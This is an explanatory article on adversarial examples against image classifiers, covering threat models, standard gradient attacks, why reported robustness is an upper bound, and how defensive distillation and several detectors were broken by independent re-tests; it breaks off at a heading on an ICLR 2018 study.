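# Claimed and independently measured robustness of defences against adversarial attacks

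## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change to the pixels that no person would notice can make a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Researchers have proposed many defences, which alter the model, its training or the way it processes inputs, and the papers proposing them usually give a figure for robustness. When other researchers attacked the same defences, they often measured far lower robustness. The best-known case is defensive distillation, a training method originally reported to cut the success rate of attacks from about 95% to about 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness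 of Neural Networks*, attacked it again and succeeded on every image.

Two groups can get such different numbers from one model because there is usually no practical way to measure robustness directly. They can only attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly, and that count depends on how well they attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, showed that a model can withstand heavy random noise and still fail on much smaller changes chosen to mislead it. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits still left 51% accuracy. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, which the researchers found by searching for the model's errors, reduced accuracy to 0%.

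### The parts of a claim

A typical claim might be 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against white-box attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 is a data set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within the budget. The rest of the claim is the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

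Papers commonly measure the budget, written ε, with one of three distances. L0 counts the pixels that differ between the original and the altered picture. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two, taken over all pixel values. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. An L0 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels completely, even from black to white, but no others. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these distances matches human perception exactly. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited, but defend them as a first test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

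No classifier can be robust if the attacker's budget is too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. In a 2015 paper, Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out that this was impossible in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and attributed the figure to a test with a single weak attack.

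The attacker's goal can also vary. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), most authors use whichever makes their own result stronger. Targeted attacks are harder, and one that succeeds also counts as a successful untargeted attack, so people who break defences use them. People who propose defences run untargeted attacks, because a model that resists those also resists targeted ones.

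Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, and often builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the real one. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures, and then ran the same attack with different degrees of access. Accuracy was 50.0% when the attack used the network's own weights, 64.2% when it used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it used a version of the network with ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should assume the attacker fully knows how the defence works. They take this from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that security must not depend on keeping the design secret. A defence may still use a small secret,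 such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack against the particular defence under test, using knowledge of how that defence works. A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks that existed before the defence was built or tested. Carlini and colleagues think static tests have very little value on their own, because people developed and tuned the existing attacks on older defences, and these attacks have a good chance of working badly or failing outright on a new one.

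### Three standard attacks

Most attacks on image classifiers use the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. While training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. The attacker uses the gradient, which shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel value to raise the loss.

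Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM. For a picture x with correct label y, a model with weights θ and a loss L, the altered picture is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The step moves every pixel value by the whole budget, ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This crude step works because small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, it shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

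Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times on a smaller scale:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

In PGD, the attacker repeatedly takes a small step of size α, moving back to the nearest allowed picture whenever a step exceeds the budget. S is the set of allowed changes, and Π is the move back. FGSM is the special case of one step with α equal to ε. Testers normally start PGD from a random point near the original picture, and often repeat it from several such points.

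The third attack, from Carlini and Wagner, turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change δ that does the job:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta) \quad\text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second is a penalty that disappears once the model gives the wrong label the attacker wants. A search over the constant c sets the balance between them. The penalty uses the logits, the classifier's raw class scores, rather than the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties, and the quality of the resulting adversarial examples varied by a factor of three. The worst penalty was cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the one that earlier work had most often suggested.

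The same network can measure as less robust when it is tested with a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The accuracy of their MNIST network fell from 95.6% under FGSM to 89.3% under PGD with a hundred steps and twenty restarts.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, which reduced its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later trained networks the same way with large budgets, but these had no robustness to PGD. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation.

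### Why the figure is an upper bound

For N test pictures, a classifier g and a distance d, the quantity that everyone would like to know is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{d(x_i,\,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x')=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the model labels the altered picture correctly and 0 if it does not, and the minimum is taken over every alteration that the budget allows, so one mislabelled alteration is enough to make the picture not robust. There are too many alterations to try them all. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows each up to 17 settings, which makes roughly 10^3780 candidates per picture. Researchers therefore run a few attacks, each of which tries a tiny number of candidates. If any attack succeeds, the picture is not robust. Otherwise it is counted as robust, although a successful alteration may exist that no attack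 found. Measured robust accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than the true value for the pictures tested.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the published robustness figure as a stand-in for the true risk, with a bias that always favours the defence. Errors in ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, can go either way and average out. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the published figure and the true risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack, which is large when the model has many adversarial examples that the attack does not find.

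Combining the results of several attacks can tighten the bound. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images before any attack. Attack A fools the model on 400 of the 900 and attack B on 500, and both succeed on 300 of the same images. At least one attack therefore succeeds on 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 images.

| | Images fooled | Images still correct | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
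|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 400 | 500 | 50% | 44% |
| Attack B | 500 | 400 | 40% | 56% |
| Better of the two for each image | 600 | 300 | 30% | 67% |

In the last two columns, robust accuracy is a share of all 1,000 images, while the success rate is a share of the 900 that the attacker had reason to attack. The bottom row is the right one to report because a real attacker can pick the attack that suits each image. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring every image by its worst result. Reporting only the best single attack, B, would overstate robustness by ten percentage points, even though the results needed for the correct figure were already available.

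In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang. The paper that proposed the defence had reported 58.6% robust accuracy. The most successful of the four attacks left 31.19%, and the four combined left 29.35%. Most of the drop came from using better attacks rather than from combining them.

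An attack can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues with a form of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and accuracy was 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on unaltered pictures. The model's scores were so extreme that the gradient of this loss came out as zero almost everywhere, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant changed none of the model's decisions but made PGD far more effective. All four attacks together brought accuracy down to 40.22%. This is gradient masking, where gradients become useless to an attacker while the adversarial examples remain. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, but a tester who relied only on this common attack and loss would have overestimated the model's robustness by almost forty percentage points.

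Attacks can only lower the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, which most defences lack. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no allowed change to a given input alters the prediction, provides one for some models. For one MNIST model, the proof guarantees at least 93.32% robust accuracy and the attacks of Croce and Hein left 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two.

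As in computer security generally, testing alone can disprove a robustness claim but cannot prove it. Herley (2016) observes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a single failure shows a system to be insecure, but no amount of trouble-free use shows it to be secure, because a flaw may not have turned up yet. Similarly, one attack that lowers accuracy to 40% disproves a claim of 50% robust accuracy, but a hundred attacks that leave it at 50% do not prove the claim. Failed attacks are some evidence of robustness if they were strong, varied and aimed at the defence, but their number alone is poor evidence. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with random testing. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

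### Measuring the gap

The gap is the robustness reported in the paper that proposes a defence minus the robustness that other people measure under the same threat model. If the team proposing the defence in the example above had run only attack A, it would have reported 50%. A second team running both attacks would have measured 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

The second team's figure is itself an upper bound, so the gap tends to understate how far the original claim was from the true robustness. The gap can also be slightly negative. Qin and colleagues reported 52.81% for a CIFAR-10 defence and Croce and Hein measured 52.84%, because Qin and colleagues had used an attack that took much more computation, with 180 restarts. In that case the original figure is the better estimate. Gaps of a point or two also deserve some caution because some papers compute their figure on only part of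 the test set.

A robustness claim specifies a threat model because any defence fails if the attacker may do enough. With a large enough budget, for example, an attacker can turn every picture grey. Likewise, if a paper had reported the 64.2% that Mądry and colleagues measured with a copied network, and a second team had then attacked with the real weights and found 50.0%, the 14-point difference would reflect the change in access. It would not be evidence that the first test was dishonest or careless. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5. Adversarial examples within an L∞ distance of 0.1 are worth publishing because they suggest the defence may be of limited practical use, but they do not break it unless they also respect the L2 limit.

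Authors cannot use this rule to justify any restriction they like. A threat model may limit what the attacker changes and knows, but Carlini and colleagues do not accept limits on how hard the attacker searches. They reject a limit of a hundred steps of gradient descent, for instance, because anyone who can compute a hundred steps can almost always compute a thousand. They also see no justification for assuming that the attacker does not know the defence exists. A defence might well satisfy such a narrow claim, but it would offer little protection once attackers learned of it.

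## Defensive distillation: the claim, the break and the authors' reply

Defensive distillation does not change a network's design or slow the network down in use. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from ordinary distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean had introduced to compress a large network into a smaller one. Researchers now also use "distillation defence" for unrelated methods that hinder others from copying a model by training on its outputs, as in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026).

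### Training at a high temperature

The method relies on a small change to softmax. For logits z₁ to z_N, softmax at temperature T gives class i the probability

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{z_l/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax uses T = 1, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Two logits of 5 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.993 and 0.007 at T = 1, but about 0.51 and 0.49 at T = 100. The order of the classes stays the same, so the temperature never changes which label the network gives.

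The defender proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labelled data with softmax at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training pictures at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", where the original label was simply "7".
3. Train a second network of the same size and design on the same pictures, using the soft labels and the same temperature.
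4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network, the distilled one, to classify new pictures.

Papernot and colleagues argued that soft labels would show the second network which classes resemble each other, so that it would not become overconfident about ambiguous pictures. They also expected a high temperature to make the output less sensitive to the input. Differentiating softmax shows how the probability of class i responds to a pixel value x_j:

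$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{l\neq i} F_i\,F_l\,\frac{\partial (z_i-z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

Raising T makes these gradients smaller for fixed logits, but the network learns its logits while training at that temperature, and the defender then sets T back to 1. Papernot and colleagues thought the weights would retain the lower sensitivity, but described this as an intuition that needed further formal analysis. They also noted that a perfectly trained second network would reproduce the teacher. Any gain in robustness therefore had to come from the imperfections of real training.

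### The original results

For their main test, Papernot and colleagues used their earlier Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes few pixels but changes each one a lot. At every step, the attacker uses gradients to find the pixels that do most to favour a chosen wrong class, and sets them to a fixed high value. The attack ends when the network outputs the chosen class or more than 112 values have been altered. This is a targeted white-box attack with an L0 budget of 112, about 14% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. The researchers took 100 pictures from each data set and aimed each at all nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

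| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The 0.45% success rate on MNIST corresponds to about four successes in 900 attempts. Distillation at a temperature of 1 made little difference on MNIST and did not help on CIFAR-10, so the protection depended on the temperature. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed very little. At T = 20, it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

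The gradients shrank as well, by a factor of up to 10³⁰ according to Papernot and colleagues. Distillation at T = 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test pictures with a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had become smoother around each picture, so that an attacker would have to change more of it. They estimated that the average change needed on MNIST had risen from 1.55% of the pixels to 14.08%. However, 14.08% is about 110 pixels, just under the attack's limit of 112, so the estimate may reflect that limit more than the network.

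The paper acknowledged that other attacks might work, including FGSM and the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues, though its authors thought distillation would probably help against those too. They were more confident that it would withstand adaptive attacks. They believed the existing attacks were close to optimal for any model, so it was unclear how an attacker could benefit from knowing about the defence, and distillation would not start an arms race.

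### Why the gradients disappeared

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* how an attacker could use that knowledge. They traced the tiny gradients to the size of the logits. During training, softmax divides every logit by T, so to get a difference of 5 between two classes after the division, the network has to produce a difference of 5T before it. At T = 100, it therefore learns logits roughly a hundred times larger than usual. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, softmax receives these large logits undivided.

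Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by measuring the L1 norm of each image's logits, which is the sum of their absolute values. The average was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large.

A two-class classifier shows the effect. Suppose its logits for an image are 5 and 0. Softmax gives the wrong class a probability p of 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007. The gradient of p with respect to the wrong class's logit is p(1 − p), also about 0.007, small but usable. With logits of 500 and 0, p is 1/(1 + e⁵⁰⁰), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, and so is the gradient. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit floating-point format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both as zero.

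This is softmax saturation, and the derivative formula above shows why it occurs with any number of classes. Every term contains the product of two different classes' probabilities, so every term is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and the others 0. This can happen without the network becoming more robust. If a distilled network's logits were exactly 100 times those of an ordinary one, the two would mislabel exactly the same pictures.

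The original results already contained signs of saturation. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, and a gradient of 10⁻⁴⁰ is close to the smallest that format can hold. They also reported the distilled CIFAR-10 network's confidence, averaging the probability it gave to the correct class and counting misclassified pictures as zero. At T = 20 the average was 81.06%, while accuracy was 81.39%. The network's average confidence on the pictures it classified correctly was therefore about 99.6%. The researchers considered the higher confidence an improvement.

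### The July 2016 break

Carlini and Wagner's main change to the attack was to divide the logits by T again:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Z(x)/T\big)$$

Z(x) stands for the logits. The attacker now works with the network at its training temperature, where the gradients are of normal size. Since the temperature never affects the predicted label, any adversarial example found this way also fools the network at temperature 1.

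Carlini and Wagner made two smaller changes to JSMA. The original attack ranks pairs of pixels by multiplying their effect on the chosen class by their effect on all the others. Carlini and Wagner used the difference instead, which worked slightly better. They also searched single pixels rather than pairs, which by their count made the search 768 times more efficient.

Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images. The success rate previously reported for the same kind of attack and network was 0.45%. The modified attack changed 36.4 pixels on average, about a third of the number the original test had allowed. It also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100.

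Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on an ordinary network for comparison, and it succeeded 86% of the time with an average of 45 pixels changed. The attack did better against the distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had modified the attack to do well against distilled networks. The original JSMA had succeeded in 95.89% of attempts on an undistilled network, so 86% is not the best an attacker can do there. The comparison is good evidence that distillation gave no useful protection, but it does little to show that distillation made the network easier to attack.

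### Two versions of the attack that failed for different reasons

As first published, JSMA uses the gradients of the logits, but Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner privately that they had used the gradients of the softmax outputs against distilled networks. That version failed because the softmax saturates and its gradients vanish. The logit version also fails on distilled networks, but saturation cannot be the reason, because the logits come before the softmax and their gradients do not vanish.

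For each pair of pixels, the version using logits calculates α, the effect of changing the pair on the logit of the chosen class, and β, the effect on the sum of all the other logits. The attack considers only pairs for which α is positive and β is negative, and chooses the one with the largest −αβ. But β gives every other class the same weight, no matter how unlikely it is. Suppose that changing a pair raises the chosen class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit from −100 to −85. The least likely class still has a probability of practically zero, so the change helps the attacker. However, if no other logit changes, β is positive and the attack rejects the pair.

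According to Carlini and Wagner, this flaw already exists in ordinary networks, and distillation magnifies it because larger logits also make irrelevant movements larger. Their explanation seems incomplete, because multiplying every logit by 100 would multiply both α and β by 100 and leave the ranking of the pixels unchanged. For the attack to fail, distillation must also have changed the relative sizes of the effects, which Carlini and Wagner did not measure separately. The break does not depend on their explanation being complete, because their modified attack divides the logits by T and then uses the softmax outputs.

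### The note of 19 July 2016

That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) published further results in favour of the defence in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They attacked MNIST networks with FGSM, allowing it to change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the test images without distillation and on under 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

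The note, dated 19 July, came after the break but does not mention Carlini and Wagner's attack. Papernot and McDaniel did not run that attack or divide the logits by T. FGSM depends on the gradient of the loss, which saturation reduces to zero, so its failure was to be expected whether or not the network was robust. The note also concerns a different threat model, with small changes to every pixel instead of large changes to a few, so even a sound result would have left the original claim about changing few pixels refuted.

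The same research group found that distilled networks were still vulnerable to FGSM examples. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and four co-authors distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when applied directly to these networks. They then trained an undistilled substitute, using only the labels that the distilled network gave to inputs they chose, and ran FGSM on the substitute. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at every temperature.

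An attacker who saw only labels therefore did better than one who knew all the weights. An attacker with the weights can also train a substitute, so a robust network could not have produced this result. The researchers suggested that distillation flattens the gradients around the training images, while the undistilled substitute keeps the gradients that FGSM relies on. This paper also introduced the term "gradient masking".

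### Stronger attacks and the size of the change

In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner followed their short July paper with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced the optimisation attack described in the previous section. They built versions of the attack for the L0, L2 and L∞ distances and retrained the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100. Earlier attacks found no adversarial examples on the distilled networks, while all three new attacks succeeded every time.

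The 100% success rate means little on its own, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large a change it made to the image. If distillation made the network more robust, the attacks would have needed larger changes. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
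|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On MNIST, fooling the distilled network took changes only about 12% to 25% larger than fooling an undistilled one. Even with the hardest target class for each image, Carlini and Wagner had to change only 36 pixels on average, far below the original limit of 112. Their L∞ results also count against the July note, because an average change of 0.18 was enough for a random target and 0.25 for the hardest, both within the 0.3 that Papernot and McDaniel had allowed for FGSM.

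Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where the attack's L2 and L∞ changes grew by roughly 80%. But the changes started out tiny, and even the larger L∞ change, 0.023, is about 6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, within the 8/255 budget that later became common. Part of the increase might also come from the attack working less well on distilled networks, since it finds small changes but doesn't guarantee the smallest.

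#### Varying the temperature

In the original tests, attacks succeeded less often as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures may have made the network more robust, or they may only have made JSMA less effective. To find out which, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with both JSMA and their own L2 attack.

With JSMA, they saw the same rapid fall in success as Papernot and colleagues. But with the L2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). That distance should have grown if higher temperatures had made the networks more robust.

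#### Attacking through another network

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients at all. They made adversarial examples on an undefended network and tried them on the distilled one, since such examples often transfer, or fool other networks as well. To make transfer more likely, Carlini and Wagner looked for pictures that the first network misclassified with high confidence. They controlled this with a parameter κ in the attack's penalty:

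$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The penalty stops falling once the score for t equals the highest score among the other classes if κ = 0, or exceeds it by 40 if κ = 40.

They first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The success rate rose with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. Distilling the second network made transfer harder but did not stop it, and success reached 100% only at κ = 40. Greater confidence generally requires a larger change to the image, so this test is better at exposing masked gradients than at measuring how much robustness remains.

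*EAD* (2017), which introduced a more general version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, later found a somewhat lower success rate. The original version transferred to a distilled MNIST network at most about 88% of the time, at κ = 40, while the new version reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. The 100% figure therefore seems to depend on the set-up, but in both papers the great majority of examples transferred.

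#### The unexplained FGSM result

Saturation does not fully explain why distillation resists FGSM. Unmodified FGSM fails on distilled networks because the gradients are almost always zero. Dividing the logits by T should have fixed this, as it had for JSMA, but distillation remained effective against FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

In the substitute experiment, FGSM pictures made on another network fool the distilled one, so a single step is enough to reach pictures that fool it. When FGSM is run on the distilled network itself, it must fail because it calculates the wrong direction for that step. Small gradients do not obviously explain this either, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient and ignores its size unless it is zero.

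### Tests by other researchers

Other groups soon reached the same conclusion about the original defence using different methods. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only a network's predicted label. The attacker starts from a heavily altered picture that the network already gets wrong, then moves it towards the original in small, partly random steps, keeping only steps where the network's prediction stays wrong. The attack needs many predictions (about 1.2 million per picture on one large network) but no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

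FGSM again failed on the distilled networks in this study, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. On MNIST, the median squared L2 distance was 0.0036 for the ordinary network and 0.0042 for the distilled one, so the attacker had to move the picture only about 8% further in unsquared distance. On CIFAR-10, the squared distance rose from 5.6 to 13 millionths, an increase of about 50% in the distance itself. Carlini and Wagner found a similar pattern, with almost no effect on MNIST and a modest one on CIFAR-10. Two quite different attacks gave similar results, which makes it more likely that distillation does give CIFAR-10 networks a little robustness, though far less than claimed.

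The attack in *EAD* succeeded on every image at several distillation temperatures on both data sets. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, also achieved 100% success with their own white-box attack. Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, tested the defence on text classifiers and found that it had minimal effect. It did not make the networks more robust or stop adversarial examples from transferring between them.

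Favourable reports have continued to appear since the break. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) describes defensive distillation as promising after a test on a data set of only 100 original samples, in which the method defended against 46% of images altered with DeepFool. That attack predates the break, and Carlini and Wagner had found that it fails on distilled networks because the gradients are zero, so success against it is weak evidence for the defence.

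### What the authors conceded, and the 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped develop the defence, acknowledged its failure gradually. In November 2016, they and two co-authors wrote in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that someone had found an attack variant "which distillation fails to mitigate on one dataset". This was accurate for the July break, which covered only MNIST, but by November Carlini and Wagner had also defeated the defence on CIFAR-10. The same paper explained how an attacker could evade distillation through a substitute network, and concluded more generally that a defence remains open to attack by transfer if it hinders the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's errors.

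The concession was plainer in February 2017. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, wrote that defensive distillation "accidentally" performs a kind of gradient masking. They thought it did more to flatten the model than to make it classify more points correctly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Papernot co-wrote, appeared nine days later and attributed the defence's weakness to attackers with more computing power. That explanation does not fit the July break well, because Carlini and Wagner's changes had greatly reduced the computation needed for JSMA's search.

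Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, then stated that attackers could evade the original method by transfer or by optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. They said the method had destroyed the gradients that attacks such as FGSM and JSMA need, without reducing the model's error. They proposed a new version that keeps the two networks but replaces the high temperature with T = 1 throughout.

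The new version relies on the first network's uncertainty. The defender trains that network normally and runs it on each training picture about 20 times, each time switching off a random selection of its neurons, a technique called dropout. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the network is uncertain about the picture. The second network has an additional "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. For a picture x with uncertainty σ(x), its training label is

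$$k_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{for the correct class}\\ \alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{for the outlier class}\\ 0 & \text{for every other class}\end{cases}$$

σ_max is the largest uncertainty in the training data, and α, which here has nothing to do with the α in JSMA, controls how much the uncertainty counts. Papernot and McDaniel set it to 0.9. At 1 or above, the network began to treat too many ordinary pictures as outliers. They also added a term to the training loss to guard against very small changes.

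They tested the revised defence more thoroughly than the original, though only on MNIST. They used a fast gradient attack, JSMA and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, and counted an attack as a failure if the network chose either the correct class or the outlier class. On an undefended network, the three attacks caused errors on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of pictures. The revised network handled a large share of the first two attacks correctly when the L2 change was below 4. It classified 97.28% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 98.41% without the defence, and marked fewer than 1% as outliers.

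Papernot and McDaniel also tested the revised defence for gradient masking, the fault that broke the first version. They made adversarial examples on substitute networks, some with the defence and some without, and tried them on the revised network. These examples worked about as well as direct attacks, whereas against the original defence they had worked far better than direct attacks. This is reasonable evidence that the new version masks gradients less. But the optimisation attack could still evade the defence at κ between 2 and 2.5, and they called their evaluation preliminary. They used general-purpose attacks and avoided the outlier class as a target, but did not design an attack around the way the new labels work.

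*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes the revised version as a follow-up that addressed the numerical instabilities of the original. No other group appears to have published a re-test of it. The independent re-tests described above all concern the 2015 method, so the evidence for the revision's robustness is still its authors' preliminary test on MNIST.

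## Re-tests of groups of defences in 2017 and 2018

To find out how often published defences fail, researchers have to choose a group of them by some rule and attack them all. The failure of defensive distillation is a result about only one method.

### Ten detectors

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Some detectors used a second neural network to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. Others looked for statistical differences between the two, blurred the picture, or added randomness to the network.

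Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. An unaware attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A fully informed attacker knows the detector and its weights. A partly informed attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has to develop the attack on a copy.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. For example, a detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with FGSM or JSMA. When Carlini and Wagner used their own optimisation attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

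The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets. The detector by Grosse and colleagues had caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's examples on MNIST, but the informed attacker evaded it every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

The most resistant detector, by Feinman and colleagues, runs the network repeatedly with dropout and flags pictures on which the predictions vary. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed with knowledge of the detector. They then rewrote the attack's loss to fool many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times larger than before, though still too small to see.

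Few of the original authors had made even a first attempt at this. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to use strong attacks, to test against an attacker who knows about the detector, and to use more data sets than MNIST. They wrote that most of the papers had followed none of these recommendations. The advice about data sets came from cases like a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels there are almost always exactly zero and attacks tend to change them. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary pictures.

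### The ICLR 2018 study

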